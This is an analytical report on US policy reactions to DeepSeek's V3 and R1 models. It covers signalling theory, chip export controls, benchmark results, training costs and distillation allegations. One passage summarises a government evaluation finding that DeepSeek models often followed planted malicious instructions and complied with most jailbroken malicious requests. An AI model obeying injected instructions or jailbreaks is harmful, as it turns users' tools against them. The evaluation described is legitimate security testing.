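# How US policy reacted to DeepSeek's early-2025 AI models

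## Statements, costly actions and demonstrated capabilities

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that R1 matched o1, a reasoning model from the US company OpenAI, on several benchmarks. DeepSeek charged far less than OpenAI and let anyone download the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its output. US technology shares fell within days. President Donald Trump called the model a wake-up call, a warning that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt took up in *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025). *DeepSeek's AI* (Petersen, 2025) notes that other commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that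 set off the space race. Congress and the Trump administration then considered how to respond to Chinese AI.

The episode serves as evidence for a wider claim about how rival states read each other. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. DeepSeek's releases revealed a capability. They did not merely announce an aim.
2. The US government answered with costly measures.
3. It had done little about earlier Chinese official statements on AI, above all the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, which set the goal of world leadership by 2030.
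4. The kind of signal explains the difference.

Conclusion: rivals respond to what a state shows or does more than to what it says.

The record can more or less settle the first three premises, but the fourth is a causal claim and could be false even if the others are true. Between the 2017 plan and R1, the US presidency changed hands twice, AI grew into a large commercial industry, and the United States built most of its present system of chip controls. Any of these might explain why Washington behaved differently in 2025.

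The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion, because the conclusion is about states and DeepSeek is a private company. According to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn tasks as a human does, and to show that Chinese firms could innovate as well as follow. Beijing may not share these ambitions. A brief on signalling in AI by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that private firms lead much of the innovation and that their interests may diverge from those of their home governments. The argument therefore needs an extra step, in which US officials took one company's model as evidence of what China can do. That inference is fair for engineers and chips but much weaker for national policy.

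### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, gives the usual reason for discounting it. If a government loses nothing by taking an action, it can take that action whether its aims are benign or malign, so the action gives an observer no credible information about those aims.

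A *costly signal* avoids this problem. It is an act that conveys information because a sender without the stated aim or strength would not do it. The act must burden an impostor more than a genuine sender, since a rich impostor could match one that was merely expensive. Political scientists borrowed the idea from economics. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces it to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on sellers whose cost of signalling varies with the quality of their product.

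In theory, talk can still be informative. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that costless messages can be more precise when the interests of speaker and listener are closer together. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* builds on this result. China and the United States both want to lead in AI, so the result gives little reason to expect their statements on that subject to be informative. But *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows how statements can inform even between rivals. A threat can damage the whole relationship, so a government that does not mean it has reason to keep quiet. The same reasoning could apply to the 2017 plan. Announcing a bid for world leadership risks provoking restrictions, and a government with no such ambition would have had little to gain by running that risk. The theory therefore does not support the claim that the United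 States was bound to dismiss the plan as "only words". The plan also had budgets and orders behind it, so it was not purely talk.

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. *Signals* are statements or actions whose meaning depends on a tacit or explicit understanding among the actors. *Indices* "carry some inherent evidence that the image projected is correct", because observers believe them to be inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions. For example, a general sends a signal by announcing that his army can reach a distant border in two days. If the army does so during an exercise, foreign observers have an index.

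Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, equates Jervis's signals and indices with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose because Jervis's signals can also be costly, while an index may cost its owner almost nothing at the time. Casler and Yarhi-Milo credit him with seeing early that a signal needs some costly word or deed behind it to be credible. The applicant who grew up in Lyon gives up nothing by speaking French, but her answer is convincing because someone who didn't know the language could not give it.

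Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. A leader *ties hands* by creating a cost they will bear later only if they back down, and *sinks costs* by bearing a cost at the outset, whatever happens next. Similarly, a shop ties its hands by offering a money-back guarantee, which costs nothing unless the goods fail, and sinks costs by spending heavily on its premises, whether or not customers come. A president who publicly pledges to defend an ally ties hands, since voters may punish a retreat, while Fearon's example of sinking costs is mobilising troops. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way to make America's worldwide commitments credible.

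In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though doing so raises the risk of war. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation combines the two methods, because the state must pay for it whether or not war comes, and it also makes victory more likely if war does come. Bluffing is possible in a model that includes both effects.

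Quek added two more types. *Installment costs* fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. A sender pays *reducible costs* up front but can recover them by following through. Quek then tested all four types in experiments. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more believable than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs added some credibility even when they were low.

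### What a demonstration reveals

The release of R1 resembles one of Jervis's indices. This report calls it a *capability demonstration*, an event that lets others observe what an actor can do, whether or not anyone meant it as a message. R1 fits neither of Fearon's types, because DeepSeek made no threat or promise to the United States that it could back down from, and the money it spent on training bought a product.

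Such an event is informative about strength for the same reason that the interview in French is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose an observer in December 2024 thought there was a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a Chinese laboratory could build a model near the American frontier. Suppose also that a laboratory with that ability would release such a model half the time, while one without it would produce something that passed for one only 1% of the time, perhaps by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Seeing an apparently near-frontier model released would then multiply the odds by 50, raising them to 50 to 4, or about 93%. These numbers are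 invented, but any plausible ones would also raise the probability.

The publication of R1 is weak evidence about whether China wants AI for military dominance or for commercial growth. A country with either aim would be glad to have a strong reasoning model, and a company in either country might well publish one. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and an observer's odds should barely change. If anything, publication is slight evidence against a plan for military surprise. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes the trade-off states face with secret military capabilities: revealing them brings political advantage, while hiding them protects their value in war. A government that planned to surprise an enemy with R1 would probably not have let that enemy download it.

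Some theorists infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities. According to what Yarhi-Milo calls the capabilities thesis, a large change in a rival's armaments is credible evidence that the rival can fight and therefore that it intends to. This reasoning applies better to tank divisions than to a general-purpose AI model, which has many civilian uses.

Demonstrations can also mislead about strength itself. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when states should unveil military technology, recommends that the United States sometimes hint at a capability that may not exist, or show off a technological dead end so that a rival wastes money on countermeasures. It also warns Americans to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian capabilities that look "too good to be true". Open weights remove much of this danger because outsiders can run the model and measure its capabilities, though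 running it doesn't show them what it cost to train or which chips were used. A vigorous response to a demonstration also doesn't prove that the rival interpreted it correctly, since the demonstration may have been meant to provoke that response.

Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders weigh such evidence in practice, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, the second-term Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Intelligence agencies tended to count weapons. Political leaders often disregarded costly signals and relied on their own expectations and on *vivid* information, which is concrete, close at hand and emotionally involving. A prime example was their personal impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, although such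 meetings required very little sacrifice from the other side.

Leaders tend to neglect dull material such as planning documents, but a working chatbot and a falling stock market are vivid evidence, so a strong reaction to R1 is easy to understand. But this tendency also suggests an alternative to premise 4. Washington may have reacted to the drama of the release, with its value as proof mattering little. If so, an equally dramatic speech might have had the same effect, and the conclusion about words and deeds would not follow.

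Many Americans read intentions into the model. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, who told Wall Street analysts that February that "we are at war with China", a claim no benchmark score supports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's opposing view that American-linked voices have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story is widely believed, in which case mistaking China's capabilities for intent could help create that intent.

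### How US chip export controls work

Much of the American response, before and after R1, consisted of *export controls*, which require a company to get a licence before it sells certain chips or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and decides on licence applications. Some controls apply to a technology, others to a country or a named buyer.

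In October 2022 BIS required licences for sales to China of advanced chips for AI and supercomputing, and of equipment for making such chips. The rule covered the A100 and H100, the leading AI chips of the American company Nvidia, which responded by designing weaker versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut the speed at which the chips exchange data with one another from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both this speed and computing performance, so it did not cover the H800, which DeepSeek used.

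A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that BIS had concluded that the chips still open to China could train AI models close to the cutting edge. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) sets out the new test, which dropped data-exchange speed and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", roughly computing power per unit of chip area. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere to companies with headquarters in China, so that they could not buy through foreign subsidiaries.

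That stopped H800 sales to China. In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which made it better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. The H200, which the United States allowed into China under conditions in January 2026, is more powerful than both the H800 and the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published the *Entity List*, which names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals, since 1997. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed party the items specified in its entry, and BIS most often starts from a presumption that it will refuse. According to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025), Americans may still deal with a listed firm, though BIS advises caution, and the restrictions do not automatically apply to the firm's separately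 incorporated subsidiaries. Because the list restricts what suppliers can send to listed parties, adding a Chinese AI developer would not, by itself, stop anyone in the United States from downloading that developer's model.

### A scale for judging the response

Premise 2 is that the United States answered with *costly* measures, and the logic of costly signals applies to the responder too. Even a government that is merely irritated can issue a statement, so accepting losses to its own firms is better evidence that it takes the matter seriously. In Quek's experiments, token costs mostly persuaded people no more than free words did, which is a reason to distinguish small costs from large ones.

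| Step | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statement | Trump's "wake-up call" |
| 2 | Letter, hearing or bill | H.R. 3447 and S. 1705, bills of 2025 on security mechanisms for chips |
| 3 | Narrow binding rule | The addition of 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List in October 2023 |
| 4 | Binding rule with a real cost to the United States | The October 2022 controls on chips and chip-making equipment |

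Only measures at the fourth step count as a *costly response*, and only they support premise 2 as it stands. A bill may propose a severe penalty, but it costs nobody anything until it becomes law. The cost at step 4 is mainly lost trade. Congressional Research Service figures show that direct US exports of chip-making equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $5.1 billion in 2022 and $4.2 billion in 2024. The controls may not account for all of that fall, but it gives a rough idea of how much trade is at stake.

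The scale measures how much a government was willing to give up, not whether the policy was wise. It also needs a rule for temporary measures. In 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 chip, and in August it approved sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Such a measure belongs at step 4 for the months in which it blocked sales, and its withdrawal counts against any claim that the United States made a lasting sacrifice.

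## What DeepSeek's models proved and what they left uncertain

Premise 1 is that DeepSeek demonstrated a capability, not just an aim. The evidence is two models: V3, a general-purpose language model released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released a month later. DeepSeek published the weights and a technical paper for each. Outsiders could therefore test the models, but they mostly had to rely on DeepSeek's account of the chips, money and data used to build them.

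### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it uses only 37 billion of them for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model handles at each step. The design, called a *mixture of experts*, splits much of the network into blocks and sends each token through a few of them. This gives V3 the capacity of a very large model with the computing needs of a much smaller one, because the computing per token depends on the parameters in use. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than the usual 16-bit ones. It also arranged the work so that chips kept computing while data moved between them. This helps on the H800, because Nvidia had reduced the speed at which those chips exchange data to satisfy the 2022 export rule.

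The mixture-of-experts design was not new. Google used it for machine translation in 2020, and DeepSeek published its own version in January 2024 (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*).

R1's reasoning came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first experiment, R1-Zero, that gave the model no worked solutions to imitate. For each maths, coding or logic question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked whether the final answer was right, or whether the code passed its tests, and whether the attempt followed the required format. Nothing scored the reasoning in between. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

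advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 point each, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with limits on how far the model can shift in one update. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong has no effect, because every attempt earns the same reward.

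R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each. (The January 2025 version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%.) The model's answers grew longer, and it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often when going back over its own steps. The answers also mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added 200,000 on writing and other general tasks, trained V3's base version on all of them, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

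Other researchers could try the method, and some did within days. On 25 January a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported applying a similar procedure to a model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of V3, using only 8,000 maths problems. According to Mercer and colleagues, the model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The result made it hard to argue that DeepSeek had fabricated the training method to hide some other source of R1's ability, though the team hadn't reproduced R1 itself.

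### How close R1 came to o1

These are the scores DeepSeek published for R1 beside those of OpenAI's o1, in the version of December 2024:

| Test | Content | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
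| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The two models performed about equally well in mathematics. The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so a lead of 0.6 percentage points amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. R1 was behind on science and code editing, and well behind on factual recall.

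DeepSeek ran these tests on R1 but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The two columns may therefore reflect different test conditions. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter for removing test questions from the training data could not catch paraphrases, so R1 may have been trained on reworded versions of some older questions. However, results from Chatbot Arena, a test that is harder to control, were consistent with the table. On this website, users compare answers from two unnamed models. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model after an adjustment for writing style.

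### The US government's own test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

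The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI built *agents*, programs that let a model carry out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

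CAISI's evaluation is much weaker evidence of how DeepSeek compared with American models in January 2025 than of how it compared later that year. The evaluation left out o1 and used GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, about seven months after R1. A model can trail GPT-5 and still have been close to the frontier when it was released. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI cautioned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", the trade outlet MeriTalk reported.

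CAISI's scores for R1 are more useful for premise 1 because they are an independent check on DeepSeek's table. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* lists R1 at 72.6% on GPQA, slightly above DeepSeek's own figure, but at only 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek had reported. Some of that gap comes from the test set-up. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and computing budget. R1 was also poorly suited to tests that require a model to act as an agent because, as DeepSeek acknowledged, it could not use tools. In January, R1 was strong at answering hard questions with definite answers, but the evidence that it could do extended software work was weak.

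Developers can also make a model look better through their choice of tests. When CAISI examined DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026, the model matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. R1's published scores may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, though nobody has measured by how much.

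### Prices and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares these prices with $15 and $60 for o1-preview, an earlier version of OpenAI's o1. R1 was about 27 times cheaper. Even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o1's extended reasoning, cost more than R1, at $2.50 and $10.

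A company can sell at a loss to win customers, so a low price doesn't prove a low cost. R1's open weights made the cost easier to check, because any hosting company could rent chips, run the model and find out what it cost to serve.

The price per token can also mislead when one model needs more tokens than another to finish the same task. CAISI therefore measured the cost of whole tasks. Across 13 benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. At least by this measure, DeepSeek had lost its price advantage over comparable American models by autumn 2025. It regained part of that advantage in 2026, when V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

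The claim that became famous concerned the cost of *training*. It comes from a short calculation in the V3 report, to which DeepSeek added figures for R1 in a later, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
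| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

The $294,000 comes on top of the cost of V3, since R1 began as V3's base version. The two costs total about $5.87 million.

The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are plausible. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the total is roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each H800 would have had to average about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of its rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large training run. Outsiders can get the parameter count from the published weights, but the token count is DeepSeek's own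 figure, so the calculation shows only that the numbers are consistent with each other.

The costs left out of the total matter more. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data, which would include failed runs. The calculation also omits salaries and the cost of buying chips. The $2 is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek described the 2,048 H800s as its own cluster. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, the cluster alone would have cost about $61 million. The R1 total also omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used Nvidia's A100 chips.

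Much of the confusion in early 2025 came from comparing this figure with what American companies were spending on data centres and research. A fairer comparison is with estimates of the computing cost of other single models. Taboga cites Stanford AI Index estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3's main saving over Llama comes from using fewer parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about eleven times as many as V3. This explains a large part of the thirtyfold difference in cost without assuming hidden chips or stolen data.

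Estimates of DeepSeek's total resources were far higher. Alexandr Wang, founder of the American data company Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, chips that US rules had barred from China since 2022. At the same illustrative price, they would be worth $1.5 billion. Wang's estimate and DeepSeek's calculation could both be correct, since a company with 50,000 chips can do its final training run on 2,048 of them. Wang's figure would rule out the popular conclusion that a start-up had reached the frontier on a budget of $6 million, which DeepSeek's paper never claimed.

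### What outsiders could check

| Claim | Who could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | Anyone who downloaded the weights | Visible in the files |
| Performance | Anyone with enough hardware | NIST's scores agree on science questions and are much lower on software repair |
| Running cost | Any hosting company | Testable from the first day |
| Training method | Other laboratories, in part | It worked on a much smaller model |
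| Training hours and cost | DeepSeek | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Number and origin of chips | DeepSeek and its suppliers | In dispute |
| Use of OpenAI's outputs | DeepSeek, and OpenAI in part through its account records | US agencies assert it without publishing their evidence |

Premise 1 is sound for the first four rows, but the training cost differs because it was a statement by an interested party that nobody could verify at the time. That puts it much closer to cheap talk than to a demonstration. Yet Taboga argues that investors were reacting largely to the cost claim when they sold chip shares that January. If so, part of the most famous reaction to DeepSeek was to an unverified claim. DeepSeek's demonstrated performance made that claim more credible, since a company that had just released a model near the level of o1 was easier to believe about how it had trained it. This complicates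 an argument that sorts signals neatly into talk and proof.

### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", meaning that it may have trained its own models on the outputs of OpenAI's. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" of this. Neither had published the evidence when Mercer and colleagues finished their analysis in early February.

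In DeepSeek's later account, Guo and colleagues write that V3's base version learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3 may have absorbed knowledge from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the last phase of this basic training. The denial covers only deliberate additions in that phase, and the data is not public. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, says in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that it is also unclear which material DeepSeek collected itself and which it took from existing public datasets.

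Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went much further in September 2026. Their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), states that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to extract training data from American models, and used this data for both V3 and R1. It calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of that data.

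The advisory deserves weight because it is an official attribution by agencies with access to secret intelligence, but it does not set out the underlying evidence. It also names GPT-5 as a source for R1 and V3, although GPT-5 did not exist until months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have contributed to the January model. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the model R1 most resembles. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it.

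DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data contained OpenAI's outputs, and the US government says that DeepSeek also gathered such outputs deliberately. How much either contributed to R1's performance is unknown. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models, and Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) covers a similar allegation about a DeepSeek model released that October. These later accusations make the charge about R1 more believable, but they aren't direct evidence for it.

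Distillation would not make R1 any less capable, but it would make the model weaker evidence of what a Chinese laboratory can build unaided. The observer in the earlier example gave a 20% chance, before the release, that such a laboratory could reach the frontier. If distillation would let a weaker laboratory release a convincing substitute 10% of the time, rather than the 1% assumed earlier, the release multiplies the observer's odds by 5 instead of 50, and the probability rises to about 56% instead of 93%. An American official who believed the allegation had good reason to be less impressed by Chinese research, and perhaps more worried about the security of American models.

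### Can a private company's model be a signal from the state?

DeepSeek belonged to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, so calling R1 a signal from Beijing in the ordinary sense would require evidence that the government had decided to send it. The most specific claim that it did is based on the release date, 20 January 2025, which was the day of Trump's inauguration. Mercer and colleagues note that some commentators saw the timing as an attempt to undermine the impression of American dominance in AI, or to spoil the launch of Stargate, a large American data-centre project.

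DeepSeek did have some freedom to choose when to release R1. It had offered a preview in November, and the V3 report shows it was already using a model from the R1 series in December. Mercer and colleagues also mention a more ordinary explanation for the timing, which is that companies wanted to release their work before Chinese New Year on 29 January. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. iFlytek had released a reasoning model on 15 January, and ByteDance released a new general model on 22 January.

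R1's release on the day of Trump's inauguration is weaker evidence of deliberate timing than it seems. If DeepSeek was going to publish in the two weeks or so before the Lunar New Year holiday, it had about a dozen working days to choose from, so the release had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of falling on inauguration day by accident. The match can therefore raise the odds of deliberate timing by a factor of about 12 at most, which would move someone who started at 1% to about 11%. Even if the timing was deliberate, Liang or a marketing department might have chosen it without the government's involvement. Trump announced Stargate a day after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have timed the release to spoil that launch only if it knew about it in advance.

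The security agencies suggest a different link to the state in their advisory, where they say the distillation campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns, and it concerns how Chinese companies gathered data, not why DeepSeek published R1. The models' political content shows that the state has some influence over the company's products. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. But influence over what a chatbot tells users about subjects such as Taiwan doesn't necessarily mean that the government plans the company's releases.

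R1 can still be evidence about China without being a message from its government, because an index in Jervis's sense needs no sender. R1 showed that a company in Hangzhou could assemble the people and methods to build a model close to o1. The Chinese state could draw on that ability by hiring those people, placing orders or issuing instructions. Units of the People's Liberation Army began using DeepSeek's chatbot in non-combat roles in March 2025.

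How far this amounts to state capability depends on how easily Beijing can use a company's skill for its own purposes, which no benchmark measures. The weights gave China no exclusive advantage, since the Pentagon could download them as easily as the Chinese army could. The knowledge of how to build the next model stayed with DeepSeek's staff, although the company had published a good deal of that knowledge too.

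## How investors and Washington noticed the models

DeepSeek published its V3 report, including the $5.6 million training figure, on 27 December 2024, and released R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the fall in share prices came a week after R1's release, on 27 January, when congressional leaders were still speaking of DeepSeek as news. R1 had not changed during that week, so the delay helps show what drew attention to it besides its capability.

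### From release to reaction

- **Monday 20 January.** DeepSeek released R1 on a US public holiday, when the stock market was closed. A few technology outlets covered it, including TechCrunch and VentureBeat, according to Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, a newsletter's day-by-day account.
- **Wednesday 22 January.** By now people had tried the model, and many agreed that it was as good as DeepSeek claimed. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal asked on X whether anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or their suppliers. Nvidia's shares hardly reacted.
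- **Thursday 23 January.** The journal *Nature* reported that R1 had thrilled scientists, as Sherwood News' *A quick and dirty timeline of the market’s DeepSeekFreak* (2025) records.
- **Friday 24 January.** Jeffrey Emanuel, a Brooklyn blogger, published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, reports that he saw 35 readers the next day. Then investors with millions of followers shared the post.
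- **Saturday 25 January.** The *Wall Street Journal* set the $5.6 million figure beside the $100 million to $1 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given as the cost of building a model.
- **Sunday 26 January.** DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart, according to Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*. OPB's *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025) puts this on Monday morning.
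- **Monday 27 January.** Nvidia fell 17%, and President Trump made his "wake-up call" remark.
- **Tuesday 28 January.** US Google searches for "DeepSeek" reached their peak.

Investors may have reacted late because they were waiting for better evidence. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, writes that they reacted only after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. The benchmark table available on 20 January came from DeepSeek itself, so investors had good reason to wait for someone else to test the model.

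But investors can also overlook public information until something draws attention to it. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* describes an extreme case, in which a Sunday *New York Times* article about possible cancer drugs sent shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed from about $12 to about $52 in one trading day. The article contained no new information, since *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the same research more than five months earlier. The shares still closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks.

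Social media posts show a similar gap between specialists and everyone else. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts mentioning DeepSeek in 17 groups of Bluesky users. Mentions rose slightly shortly after 20 January in the groups closest to AI practice, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, but stayed largely flat until 27 January in groups further from the subject. Over January and February, only 4.0% of accounts in the political science group mentioned DeepSeek, compared with 9.7% in computer science. This pattern fits the press timeline, although Bluesky users are not a sample of investors or officials.

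Attention probably explains a good part of the delay. The training figure was a month old, and according to Surface Area, people on X had covered virtually every angle on R1 by midweek. The app's ranking was new, but it measured popularity, and a free chatbot can be popular without being near the frontier. V3 is a less useful comparison than it seems, because DeepSeek published it between Christmas and New Year and it was not a reasoning model like o1.

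Leaders in Washington spoke as if R1 had only just been released. In the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, refers on 27 January to "today's announcement from China", a week after the release. On the same day the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said China was trying to get ahead on AI, "as you've seen the last day or so", according to Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). The administration also appeared to have been caught by surprise, according to Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). These remarks don't prove that nobody in government had noticed R1 earlier, since specialist staff may well have read the paper and politicians have an incentive to speak when the public is listening. A week is also a short time for any legislature to react.

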